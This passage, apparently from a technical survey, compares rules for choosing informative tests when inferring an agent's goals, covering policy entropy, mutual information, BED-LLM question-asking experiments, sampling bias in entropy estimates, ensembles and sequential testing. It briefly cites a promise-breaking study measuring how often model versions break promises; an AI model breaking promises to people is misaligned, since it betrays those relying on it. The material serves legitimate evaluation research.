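Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) proposed the first rule for choosing tests in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they suggested watching the agent where the investigator is least certain about its policy. Later papers call this uncertainty *policy entropy*. It is easily confused with action entropy, but the two treat random behaviour very differently.

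To calculate policy entropy, the investigator takes one action in one state and looks up the probability that each hypothesis gives it. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into equal buckets, and each hypothesis puts its credence into the bucket that contains its probability. The investigator calculates the entropy of the credence across the buckets, repeats this for every action and takes the average. With ten buckets, the five tests score as follows:

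| Test | Probability of "left" under the two hypotheses | Policy entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.10 | 1 | 0.620 |
| C | 0.55, 0.45 | 1 | 0.007 |
| D | 0.50, 0.95 | 1 | 0.205 |
| E | 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Randomness that the hypotheses agree on doesn't count, so both useless tests correctly score zero. The workshop paper is mistaken when it says that ties like those in jail mislead this rule. Every hypothesis gives each action in jail a probability of 0.2, so all the credence goes into one bucket and the entropy is zero. (With ten buckets, 0.2 lies exactly on a boundary. Small errors in the estimated probabilities could spread the credence over two buckets and produce a high score after all.)

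Policy entropy depends only on whether two probabilities fall into different buckets, not on how far apart they are, so C scores as high as B. Probabilities of 0.91 and 0.99 share a bucket and score zero, although a test with those probabilities yields nearly four times as much information as C. Narrower buckets would detect such differences, but they would also give the maximum score to ever smaller ones.

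Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, each with two actions, and an agent with $\beta = 2$. In the first state, each action is worth 3 points with probability 0.9 and 2 points with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The two are equal with probability 0.82, in which case the agent chooses between them at random. Otherwise one is better by a point, and the agent picks it 88% of the time. In the second state, one action is worth 1 point and the other is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability. The agent will almost certainly take the better action, with probability 0.9997 if it is worth 5 and 0.999994 if it is worth 7.

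If every distinct probability has its own bucket, policy entropy is 0.860 bits for the first state and 1.0 for the second, so the investigator would choose the second. But the mutual information is about 0.085 bits for the first state and 0.00015 for the second, more than 500 times higher for the first. Learning whether the better action in the second state is worth 5 or 7 would provide a full bit of information, but the agent's behaviour hardly reveals it. The agent fails to choose the better action about once in 3,000 runs if that action is worth 5 and once in 163,000 if it is worth 7.

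The example doesn't apply to the rule the team ran, which used ten buckets. Both probabilities in the second state fall into the top bucket, so the score would be zero and the investigator would correctly choose the first state. Test C is a better illustration because 0.45 and 0.55 lie on either side of a bucket boundary.

In Lopes and colleagues' own experiments, their rule worked best when a few unknowns determined the agent's behaviour everywhere. On a 15-by-15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, the rule needed about a third as many observations as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. In another simulation, an almost perfectly reliable agent moved along a line towards an unknown point. Each of the investigator's choices roughly halved the interval that could still contain the point, and halving is the best strategy when there is no noise.

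On a 10-by-10 grid where every square had its own unknown reward, the rule had no clear advantage over random sampling. Lopes and colleagues attribute this to the grid's lack of structure, which means that observing behaviour in one part reveals little about the rest. That may not be the whole explanation, because the random grids of Bajgar and colleagues also lack structure, and information gain still beat random choice on the 7-by-7 version.

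### Questions with uncertain answers

In a newer version of this problem, a language model learns about a person by asking questions. Each possible fact about the person is a hypothesis, each question is a test, and the person's answer takes the place of the agent's action.

Much of this work began by assuming that answers contain no randomness. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, study vague requests, such as a coding instruction that several different programs would satisfy. Their method samples possible solutions from a language model and looks for the best question to ask the user. They assume that the user always answers truthfully and that each question has only one correct answer for any given solution. If the remaining solutions are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question then splits them in half, as with the noise-free rules of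 Seung and colleagues. With eight solutions, an even split yields 1 bit of information, while a split of seven to one yields 0.54 bits.

The assumption simplifies the calculation and is often reasonable for questions about what a program should do. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes answer wrongly or don't know. They chose not to model this, but mention that other methods might penalise questions whose answers would remain uncertain even if the solution were known. Subtracting the expected within-hypothesis entropy is one such penalty.

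Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, found the same assumption in five earlier methods, including this one, and dropped it. They explain why with a game of Twenty Questions in which the hidden answer is a famous person. So far the player knows only that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. The figures are illustrative:

| Question | Predictive entropy | Expected within-hypothesis entropy | Mutual information |
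|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the question about metal is hard to predict, but knowing who the person is would barely help. Predictive entropy therefore ranks this question far above the one about artists, which is 15 times as informative. The best question, the one about Europe, still ranks first in this example, so a player who used predictive entropy would waste a turn only when no question that good was available.

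The uncertainty here differs slightly from an agent's randomness, because a particular singer presumably has a settled opinion about thrash metal and the model lacks information about it. This difference doesn't affect the choice of the next question, since an answer that the player can't connect with any particular person is useless whatever the reason. It would matter if the player repeated a question, because a person with a settled opinion would give the same answer, while an agent that answers at random might not.

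### Twenty Questions with and without the subtraction

In BED-LLM, the language model proposes a varied set of possible answers to the game. The program discards those that conflict with earlier replies and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions and gives the probability of a "yes" to each question for each remaining answer. The program uses these probabilities to calculate the mutual information for each question and asks the question with the highest value. A second language model, which knows the hidden answer, replies.

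The comparison included two versions without the subtraction. *Split* assumes that each candidate gives a definite answer and picks the question that divides the candidates most evenly, like a vote with one answer per hypothesis. *Entropy* uses the same probabilities as the full method but ranks questions by predictive entropy alone. The team tested six language models released in 2024 on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. The table shows how often each model had found the answer by the end of the game, in per cent, in the order Split / Entropy / mutual information:

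| Model | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 / 79 / 88 | 53 / 55 / 72 | 38 / 37 / 49 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 88 / 93 | 63 / 64 / 86 | 40 / 49 / 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 / 54 / 63 | 35 / 36 / 58 | 12 / 15 / 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65 / 68 / 79 | 43 / 46 / 55 | 46 / 48 / 55 |
| Mistral-Large | 85 / 83 / 95 | 63 / 68 / 91 | 51 / 52 / 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87 / 85 / 95 | 56 / 59 / 84 | 51 / 51 / 62 |

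Mutual information did best in all 18 cases. Its average lead over Entropy was 9 percentage points for animals, 20 for celebrities and 10 for things. Each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the consistent direction is very unlikely to be. Entropy beat Split by only 2 points on average. Using probabilities instead of definite answers therefore helped little until the program also subtracted the uncertainty within each hypothesis. The subtraction needs no further calls to the model, because both terms come from the same probabilities.

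The lead may be largest for celebrities because there are many facts about a famous person that a language model doesn't know. Choudhury and colleagues do not test this explanation.

They did test what happens when the score is right and the credences are wrong. In this version, the program still maximises mutual information, but it takes its candidates directly from the language model without checking them against earlier replies. The success rate fell to 27% on average, compared with 71% for the full method and 58% for Entropy. It was lower than Entropy's in every one of the 18 cases. (The unchecked candidates may have spoiled the final guesses as well as the questions.)

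Another version instead calculated the score as the expected fall in uncertainty about the hidden answer. The two calculations can give different scores for a language model, because its guesses after seeing a reply can differ from what Bayes' rule implies. This version succeeded only 42% of the time on average. The team recommends measuring uncertainty in either the replies or the hypotheses, whichever are simpler. In this game, a "yes" or "no" is much simpler than a list of everything the hidden answer might be.

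The method's way of updating on replies would need to change for an agent that acts at random. The program discards a candidate hypothesis if an observed reply was too unlikely under it, and gives all the survivors equal weight. This does little harm when most replies are nearly certain, as they are for good questions in the game. But suppose the agent goes left in test D, which is nearly twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. The program would discard neither hypothesis, so the credences would stay at one half each, whereas Bayes' rule would move them to about 0.34 for the first and 0.66 for the second.

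### Preferences about films

The second task in BED-LLM is closer to inferring a goal. The program asks a simulated user five multiple-choice questions to find out what kind of films the user likes. The user is a language model given one of 200 written profiles. After each question, the program recommends ten films, which the user rates from 1 to 5.

In this task, it is easy to find questions whose answers are unpredictable but useless. People differ in their favourite flavour of ice cream, so a question about it has high predictive entropy, but the answer doesn't help with recommending films. Split does not apply to this task, because no profile determines every answer. Choosing questions by entropy did no better than telling the model to ask good questions, while choosing them by mutual information led to higher-rated recommendations. The advantage of mutual information was clearest when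 the questioner and the user were different kinds of model. This is encouraging, because a real user would not share the questioner's probabilities either.

### Training a model to ask informative questions

Scoring many questions at every turn takes a lot of computation. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, instead trained language models to ask informative questions directly. During training on Twenty Questions, they rewarded a model for the mutual information of its question and for finding the answer within a few turns. They added the second reward because a model can ask informative questions without ever guessing.

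They tested two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on animals and plants. Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate and raised that of the larger, 14-billion-parameter model by 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of the four comparisons and used less than a twenty-fifth of the computation per game. With the larger model, BED-LLM did better than the trained model on plants but much worse than even the untrained model on animals. The consistent gains that Choudhury and colleagues reported may therefore depend on the model and on details of the set-up. Both methods use mutual information, so the comparison doesn't show whether it is a better score than predictive entropy.

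In all of these studies of language models, the hidden quantity is something the experimenters supplied, such as an animal, a celebrity or a description of someone's taste in films, rather than what the model itself is trying to achieve. The grid experiments do infer an agent's rewards from its actions, but the agent follows a formula the investigator already knows. There is therefore only indirect evidence that mutual information would also be the best guide to the goals of a language-model agent.

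## Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

So far, the probabilities in every test have been known. An investigator can calculate them if each hypothesis is a reward function and the agent follows the Boltzmann formula. But some hypotheses are available only as systems to run, such as a copy of a language model trained to pursue a particular goal. The investigator then has to simulate each hypothesis several times in a candidate test, count the actions, and use the observed frequencies in place of the probabilities. The investigator tests the agent itself only after using these runs to choose a test.

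Scores computed from observed frequencies are affected by the agent's randomness, which they are supposed to exclude. Suppose both hypotheses predict a fair coin toss, as in test A, and ten simulated runs of each produce six "lefts" under one and four under the other. The mutual information calculated from these counts is 0.03 bits, although the true value is zero. Swapping the counts gives the same result. Because the estimate is never negative, such errors do not cancel, and a useless test looks informative on average.

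### How large the error is

The error comes from the entropies. Ten tosses of a fair coin split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and any other split has an entropy below 1 bit. Miller worked out the average shortfall in 1955, and Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives a short derivation. If $\pi$ is the true policy and $\hat\pi$ the frequencies in $n$ runs, then

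$$H(\hat\pi) = H(\pi) + \sum_a \bigl[\pi(a)-\hat\pi(a)\bigr]\log_2 \pi(a) - D(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi).$$

The middle term averages to zero, because each frequency is right on average. The KL divergence is never negative, so the estimated entropy is too low on average. When the frequencies are close to the true probabilities, the divergence is approximately

$$D(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi) \approx \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_a \frac{[\hat\pi(a)-\pi(a)]^2}{\pi(a)}.$$

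The squared error of a frequency averages $\pi(a)[1-\pi(a)]/n$, so each action contributes $[1-\pi(a)]/n$ to the sum. The total over $A$ possible actions is $(A-1)/n$, so the entropy estimate is too low by about $(A-1)/(2n\ln 2)$ bits.

Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, and the two have different errors. With $K$ equally credible hypotheses that all predict the same policy, the predictive entropy rests on all $nK$ runs, but each within-hypothesis entropy rests on only $n$. The investigator therefore subtracts too little, and the score is too high by about

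$$\frac{A-1}{2n\ln 2}-\frac{A-1}{2nK\ln 2}=\frac{(A-1)(K-1)}{2nK\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, derived the same expression for the neuroscience problem of measuring how much information a neuron's response gives about the stimulus shown to an animal. The stimulus corresponds to the hypothesis, and the response to the action. They also found that fixing the number of runs per stimulus changes the error slightly. For hypotheses with different policies, fixing the number of runs makes the error somewhat larger.

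With two hypotheses, four equally likely actions and ten runs of each hypothesis, the formula gives 0.108 bits of false information, about fifteen times the true score of test C. With a hundred runs of each, it gives 0.011. The formula is an approximation that works best when runs greatly outnumber actions. Paninski also gives an exact expression for the average entropy estimate, which puts the error at 0.133 bits for ten runs. The same expression gives the following averages for useless tests, in which both hypotheses choose uniformly among the possible actions:

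| Number of possible actions | Average estimate, 10 runs per hypothesis (bits) | Average estimate, 100 runs per hypothesis (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (test A) | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.011 |
| 5 (the jail square) | 0.183 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.07 |

If every hypothesis is certain of the same action, all the runs are identical and the estimate is correct. The error grows with the number of actions that can occur, so it inflates the scores of the same kind of test that predictive entropy overrates. With twenty equally good actions and ten runs, a useless test appears about as informative as B actually is. How evenly the agent spreads its choices matters less, provided the rarer actions still occur in the runs. For test E, where both hypotheses choose "left" 95% of the time, the average estimate from ten runs is 0.033 bits, not much below test A's.

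Free text is the extreme case. If a language model words its reply differently in every run and the investigator counts each wording as a separate action, every reply appears to identify the hypothesis that produced it. As Panzeri and Treves point out, the calculated score then equals the entropy of the set of hypotheses. With two hypotheses that is 1 bit, the highest possible score, even if the replies have nothing to do with the goal.

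### Picking the highest of many estimates

An investigator usually estimates the scores of many tests and runs the one with the highest estimate. This makes the problem worse, because chance has probably inflated the highest estimate.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate tests, all as useless as A, and the investigator simulates each hypothesis ten times in each test. The estimates average 0.04 bits, but there is a 58% chance that at least one is 0.49 bits or more, over twice the true score of test D. A test would get an estimate that high if, for example, the simulated agent went left ten times under one hypothesis and three times under the other. The investigator would then run that test on the real agent and learn nothing about its goal.

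Subtracting the average error would not help, because it lowers all 1,000 estimates equally and leaves the same test in first place.

### Committees that are too small

Simulating too few runs makes a score too high, while including too few hypotheses makes it too low. With a committee of $K$ equally weighted hypotheses, no test can score more than $\log_2 K$ bits, even if the investigator knows every member's policy exactly.

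If eight goals are equally credible, a test in which each goal leads to a different action yields 3 bits, because a single run reveals the goal. A test in which four goals lead to one action and four to another yields 1 bit. If an investigator draws two committee members at random, the estimated score for either test is at most 1 bit. The estimates average 0.875 bits for the first test and 0.5 bits for the second, so the first test appears less than twice as informative as the second, when it is actually three times as informative.

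The score also underestimates the true information when it is far below this limit, because each member pulls the committee's average prediction towards its own. When the hypotheses differ only slightly, the score from a committee of $K$ independently drawn members is on average about $1-1/K$ of the true information, which is half for two members and nine tenths for ten. This error matters less than the limit, because it reduces the scores of different tests by similar proportions.

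*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) compared ensembles of 2 to 50 trained models on tabular data and found their uncertainty estimates fairly stable. In image tasks, five models gave much the same results as ten, with some exceptions in noisy settings such as training on 1% of the data. A small ensemble may therefore be good enough for many purposes.

Enlarging the committee can make the scores noisier when the members' policies are estimated from simulated runs. Suppose the investigator has 200 runs of a test with four equally likely actions. Two hypotheses with 100 runs each produce about 0.01 bits of false information, while twenty hypotheses with ten runs each produce about 0.2 bits. A larger committee improves coverage, but it needs more runs in total to avoid a large increase in noise.

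### Getting a better estimate

If the software that simulates a hypothesis can report the probability of each action, the best solution is to put those probabilities into the formula instead of estimating them by counting. Choudhury and colleagues did this in Twenty Questions, where they took the probability of a "yes" from the language model.

Toney and Wails, in *Certain but not Probable?*, warn that the probabilities a language model gives to words may not match the theoretical probabilities of the outcomes. This matters when the model is predicting another agent's actions. When the model is itself the hypothesis, as with a copy trained to pursue a goal, and its action is a single word, its word probabilities are its policy. A model that reasons at length before it acts may reach a different probability in each run. The investigator can then record the probability at the moment of choice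 and average it over the runs, which is less noisy than counting the choices.

If only counts are available, the investigator can subtract the expected error. The formula uses the number of actions that can occur, which is hard to know because it is often higher than the number seen so far and often lower than the number conceivable. Panzeri and Treves chose the number for which the expected number of different responses matched the number they had seen. They tested this on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 response categories. Bringing the error down to a few per cent took 256 runs per stimulus without the correction and about 16 with it. They advise against using more response categories than runs per stimulus.

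The correction removes only part of the error. In the example with four actions and ten runs, it reduces the average error from 0.133 bits to 0.025, which is still more than three times the true score of C. Some corrected scores will be negative, and the investigator should leave them that way, since raising them to zero would increase the average again.

When there are far fewer runs than possible outcomes, no standard correction works. Paninski shows that the usual correction recovers only about 0.7 bits of the missing entropy. In his simulations with 500 equally likely outcomes, the true entropy is almost 9 bits, but an estimate from ten observations can never exceed 3.3 bits. Repeating the experiment gives nearly the same wrong estimate each time, so a narrow error bar does not mean the estimate is close to the truth.

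Merging outcomes reduces the error because it leaves fewer probabilities to estimate. For the promise-breaking task, the investigator can record just whether the model broke its promise, whatever words it used. Merging loses information if the hypotheses predict different probabilities for the merged outcomes, so the investigator has to choose the categories with the goals in mind. They should choose them before looking at the runs, because categories chosen to fit the data can make the hypotheses appear to differ when they don't. With two categories and 300 runs per hypothesis, the number Højmark and colleagues used per condition, the false information is only about 0.001 bits.

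Investigators can also use the variance score, the corrected form of sampled votes. For two hypotheses, it is half of the rate at which runs from different hypotheses disagree minus the rate at which two separate runs from the same hypothesis disagree. Two runs per hypothesis are enough to estimate both rates without bias, so a useless test scores zero on average however many actions it has, though individual estimates still vary by chance.

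A *shuffling check* estimates how much apparent information chance alone would produce. The investigator pools all the runs of a test, reassigns them at random to the hypotheses, and recalculates the score. Shuffling breaks any link between hypothesis and action, so any information the new score shows is due to chance. Repeating this many times gives a noise floor. If the test's original score lies within the range of the shuffled scores, it is no evidence that the test is informative.

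Panzeri and Treves show that subtracting the average shuffled score can remove too much when the hypotheses predict different actions. Suppose the agent always goes left under one hypothesis and always goes right under the other. Ten runs under each give the correct score of 1 bit, so there is no error to remove. After shuffling, both groups contain a mixture of lefts and rights, and the score averages about 0.04 bits. Subtracting this would make a perfect test's score too low because of randomness that neither hypothesis predicts. The shuffled score is a reasonable estimate of the error only when every hypothesis gives every action some probability.

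Shuffling does not correct the inflation that comes from picking the highest estimate either. If the investigator keeps every test that beats 95% of its own shuffled scores, up to about 50 of 1,000 useless tests will pass. The investigator can correct for this by simulating the leading candidates again and scoring them only on the new runs. Chance inflated the first estimates of these tests, but it is no more likely to inflate their new estimates than those of any other test. An investigator might use ten runs per hypothesis to reduce 1,000 tests to 20, and then a hundred new runs to choose among those. Pooling the old runs with the new would keep part of the inflation.

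### Whether trained ensembles can tell the two apart

Sometimes the investigator has no simulator and trains several neural networks to predict the behaviour instead. Networks that start from different random settings and learn from the same data form a *deep ensemble*. The average entropy of their predictions is supposed to measure randomness in the outcome, and their disagreement what they have not yet learned. The networks may disagree because they have learned the same behaviour badly, so their disagreement does not always reflect a difference between goals.

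*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports the first large test, which applied twelve methods, including deep ensembles, to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For every method, the two parts of the uncertainty had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, so photographs that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but the paper estimates that this accounted for at most 0.45. It concludes that the subtraction does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

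de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, objected that a correlation cannot settle the matter. If noisy items really are the ones a model knows least about, accurate estimates will be correlated too. The team changed one thing at a time instead. They reduced the amount of training data, which should raise only disagreement, and then randomly swapped labels, which should raise only the estimate of noise.

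For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, disagreement had a correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy lost to scarce data and only 0.015 with the accuracy lost to noisy labels, which is close to ideal. The estimate of noise did worse because it was also strongly correlated with the amount of data. The team also fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights on a smaller image collection. These networks disagreed very little, and their disagreement and their noise estimate each had a correlation of at least 0.90 with changes that should have affected only the other. According to de Jong and colleagues, Mucsányi's team had also used pretrained networks for ImageNet, which may explain some of their result. Scores from a committee built by fine-tuning one language model several times may therefore be unreliable.

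The team acknowledges that these figures are averages over a whole dataset. Choosing a test also requires the scores to rank individual situations correctly.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, checked individual cases by generating data for which they could calculate the right answer. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, produced new outcomes from known random functions with known noise, and compared 17 methods with the truth. The rank correlation between the noise and the uncertainty about the function was 0.42 for the true values and 0.36 for deep ensembles' estimates, so on this measure the ensembles did not mix the two more than they should. The team, which includes Mucsányi, concluded that the problem is less severe than earlier work had suggested. When they also counted a model's systematic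 errors as part of the uncertainty about the function, most methods did mix the two too much.

The methods that separated the two best were also not always the most accurate. Across the 17 methods, the estimates of ignorance had rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.69 with the team's main measure of the truth. In all the experiments, the methods predicted numbers, so the results do not show how well ensembles rank tests with a few discrete actions.

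High scores need particular caution. Kirsch and Gal found that a deep ensemble's predicted probabilities become less reliable as its members disagree more, and the investigator is looking for the situations in which the members disagree most.

Some researchers have tried to change the method instead. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a model to predict the model's errors and the ambiguity of the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. Applying the method to an agent would require observing it repeatedly in the same situations, since a single action doesn't show how much the agent's behavior varies in a given situation.

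Ober, Power and colleagues (2025) argue in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* that BALD itself can fail to separate noise from ignorance. They instead score the spread of the predicted probabilities, much as the variance score does. This made the classifier marginally more accurate on one image dataset, with five repetitions, when items were chosen one at a time. The result is weak evidence against BALD's formula, because errors in the network's approximate credences could explain such a small difference.

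The evidence for language models is less encouraging. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that existing estimators work well on questions with a single right answer but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. Even predictive entropy works when there is no ambiguity, so success on unambiguous questions is little evidence that an estimator would recognise an agent choosing at random.

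The answer also depends on the ensemble's inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the split between noise and ignorance as a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the type of model and its inputs. If an agent goes left when a lamp is on and right when it is off, networks that do not receive the lamp's state will all learn to predict that the agent's choice is random. Because they agree, the test will score close to zero, even though a network that received the lamp's state could predict the agent perfectly.

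## Repeating a test, or removing the agent's randomness

Even the best available test can have a noisy outcome. One run of B that ends in "left" still leaves the second hypothesis with a credence of almost 0.1, and one run of C leaves the two hypotheses with nearly equal credences. The investigator can repeat the test or try to remove the agent's randomness.

### Fresh and fixed randomness

Repetition helps only if each run is a new draw from the agent's policy. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls noise *persistent* if repeating a question always gives the same answer. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor who repeats a test on the same patient can correct a measurement error but otherwise learns nothing new.

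Suppose the first run of B ends in "left". If the agent makes a new random choice on each run, a second run of B is expected to give 0.26 bits, more than any of the other four tests. If the outcome is fixed, a second run gives no information, and the investigator should switch to D, which is now expected to give 0.06 bits.

Ober and colleagues show the version of BALD that chooses several tests at once picking the same noisy point twice, and they count this as a fault. Their criticism is fair if every item has one permanent label, but if the agent makes a new random draw on each run, repeating the test may be the best option available.

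When a language model samples its answers, each run is a new draw, but the draws may hardly differ. *CogGym* (2026) compared how much models' repeated answers varied at temperature 1 with how much answers varied among people. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%.

This can mislead an investigator whose hypotheses predict more variation. If the agent went left 23 times in a row in test C, the odds on the first hypothesis by Bayes' rule would be 101 to 1. But even under that hypothesis, the streak would have a probability of about one in a million. More likely, some detail of the wording determines the choice, and the 23 runs amount to one observation. Using several wordings of the same situation would give results closer to independent draws, provided the hypotheses make the same predictions for each wording.

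### How many runs a test needs

With fresh randomness, every run multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two predicted probabilities, so the evidence in bits adds up. If the first hypothesis is true, a run yields $D(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2)$ bits in its favour on average. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes log₂ 99, or 6.63 bits, so the number of runs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\log_2 99}{D(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2)}.$$

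If the second hypothesis is true, the two policies change places.

| Test | Bits per run if the first hypothesis is true | Runs | Bits per run if the second is true | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| B | 2.88 | 2.3 | 3.43 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.029 | 229 | 0.029 | 229 |
| D | 1.20 | 5.5 | 0.71 | 9.3 |
| E | 0 | never | 0 | never |

In practice B takes two or three runs. Two "rights" put the odds at 324 to 1 on the second hypothesis, but two "lefts" give only 90 to 1 on the first, so the investigator needs a third run. D takes about six runs if the first hypothesis is true and about ten if the second is. Two "rights" at the start reach 100 to 1 on the first hypothesis, but it takes eight "lefts" in a row to pass 99 to 1 on the second.

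In A, each action multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5, which is 1. After a million runs, the investigator would know very precisely that the coin is fair, but the odds would still be even because both hypotheses predicted a fair coin. In C, each "left" multiplies the odds by only 11/9, but about 230 runs of C settle the question as firmly as two or three runs of B.

The estimate depends heavily on the predictions. If the two hypotheses in C really implied probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, reaching the same odds would take more than 1,400 runs, because the evidence per run shrinks with the square of the gap between the probabilities.

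The number of runs needed varies similarly in the promise-breaking task. If two hypotheses had predicted the rates that Højmark and colleagues found for the late version of the model, 87% and 9%, about three runs would have been enough to tell them apart. With the early version's rates of 40% and 24%, it would have taken about 75 to 80. The team had no predicted rates and had to estimate both from the runs, which takes more data. With 300 runs per condition, the early version's gap of 16 percentage points is about four times its standard error.

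### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

Instead of fixing the number of runs in advance, the investigator can check the odds after every run and stop when they reach a chosen level. Abraham Wald developed this method, called *sequential testing*, in the 1940s. For C, the investigator stops when the agent has taken one action 23 more times than the other. This takes about 225 runs on average, compared with about 540 if the number is fixed in advance, for the same 1% chance of error.

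Checking so often does not undermine the result. If the second hypothesis is true, the chance that the odds ever reach 99 to 1 in favour of the first is at most 1 in 99, however long the investigator continues. (This assumes that one of the two hypotheses is right.)

Wald's experimenter repeats one given test. Chernoff's 1959 method also lets the experimenter choose which test to run next, as *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) explains. The choice depends on which hypothesis currently looks true. If it is the first, the experimenter picks the test with the highest $D(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2)$, because this is how fast credence in the second hypothesis will fall if the first is true.

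This rule can disagree with mutual information. Suppose the credence in the first hypothesis is already 0.99, and compare D with its mirror image, where the first hypothesis predicts "left" with probability 0.95 and the second predicts a coin toss. Mutual information is 0.007 bits for D and 0.012 for the mirror image, because the mirror image gives more evidence against the first hypothesis if it is false. But the first hypothesis is probably true, and if it is, D yields 1.20 bits of evidence per run and the mirror image only 0.71.

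Chernoff concludes that choosing tests by expected information gain is generally not the fastest method when the investigator wants to be extremely sure, and suggests this is because it looks only one step ahead. His own rule, however, may concentrate on uninformative tests early on, because it gives an early guess about which hypothesis is true as much weight as a well-supported one. He cites simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot in which an approximation to information gain needed fewer observations than his rule when the accepted chance of error was about 5%. An investigator who starts from even odds and wants 99 to 1 is closer to that case than to extreme certainty.

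When there are many hypotheses, repeating one test until its result is beyond doubt is wasteful. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies yes-or-no questions whose answers are sometimes wrong, with an independent error each time. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer works, but the paper's upper bound on the number of questions needed then grows faster with the number of hypotheses than it would without noise. Updating the credences after each answer, before choosing the next question, avoids this faster growth under certain conditions on the questions and hypotheses.

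### When runs cost different amounts

If some tests cost more than others, Chernoff advises dividing each test's information by its cost. Kawamura's *Asymptotic Behavior of Sequential Design with Costs of Experiments* works this out for an experimenter who must decide which of two experiments succeeds more often. The promise-breaking study is a problem of this kind, since it tests which copy of the model breaks its promise more often.

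B takes fewer resources than C to reach a conclusion, unless one run of B takes about 100 times as much as one run of C. The choice between B and D can depend on which hypothesis is true. If the first is true, D is more efficient when a run of it takes less than 42% of the resources of a run of B. If the second is true, the threshold is 21%. If a run of D takes 30% as much as a run of B, the investigator should prefer D when the first hypothesis looks more likely and B when the second does.

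*Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) describes a problem in which an observer incurs a cost for each process they inspect. A version of Chernoff's rule that ignores this cost always inspects every process at once, since this is the most informative choice, so it finishes quickly but at a high total cost.

How sure the investigator should aim to be also depends on how bad a wrong conclusion is compared with doing more runs. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) minimises the expected number of runs plus $1/\kappa$ times the chance of a wrong conclusion, which treats a wrong conclusion as being as bad as $1/\kappa$ runs. If $\kappa$ is 0.01, a wrong conclusion is as bad as 100 runs. Two or three runs of B are then worth doing, because they cut the chance of a wrong conclusion from 50% to about 1%. But 230 runs of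 C are more than twice as bad as the mistake they are meant to prevent, so the investigator should look for another test or accept a less certain answer.

(The penalty per question in the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues does a similar job, but it weighs each question's cost against bits rather than against the harm of a wrong conclusion.)

Preparing a test can take much more resources than running it. The promise-breaking task, for example, required thousands of documents and extra training. Once an investigator has prepared a test like that, running it again may be a better use of resources than preparing and running a slightly more informative one.

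### Advice on repeating evaluations

Recent guidance on evaluating language models recommends repetition, though usually for purposes other than separating goal hypotheses. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells evaluators to run several trials per item, balance the number against their budget and record their choice. It suggests a small pilot run first to limit costs. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that more trials per item make an estimate of accuracy more precise. *Beyond the Singular*, by Zhang, Cai and Chen, criticises evaluations that use a single random sample or switch sampling off, because both practices hide how much the model's answers vary.

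*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives a rule for how many repeats are enough. Evaluators run 100 randomly chosen items ten times each, then calculate the variance between runs of the same item and the variance between the items' average scores. Further repeats add little once the variance between runs, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the variance between items.

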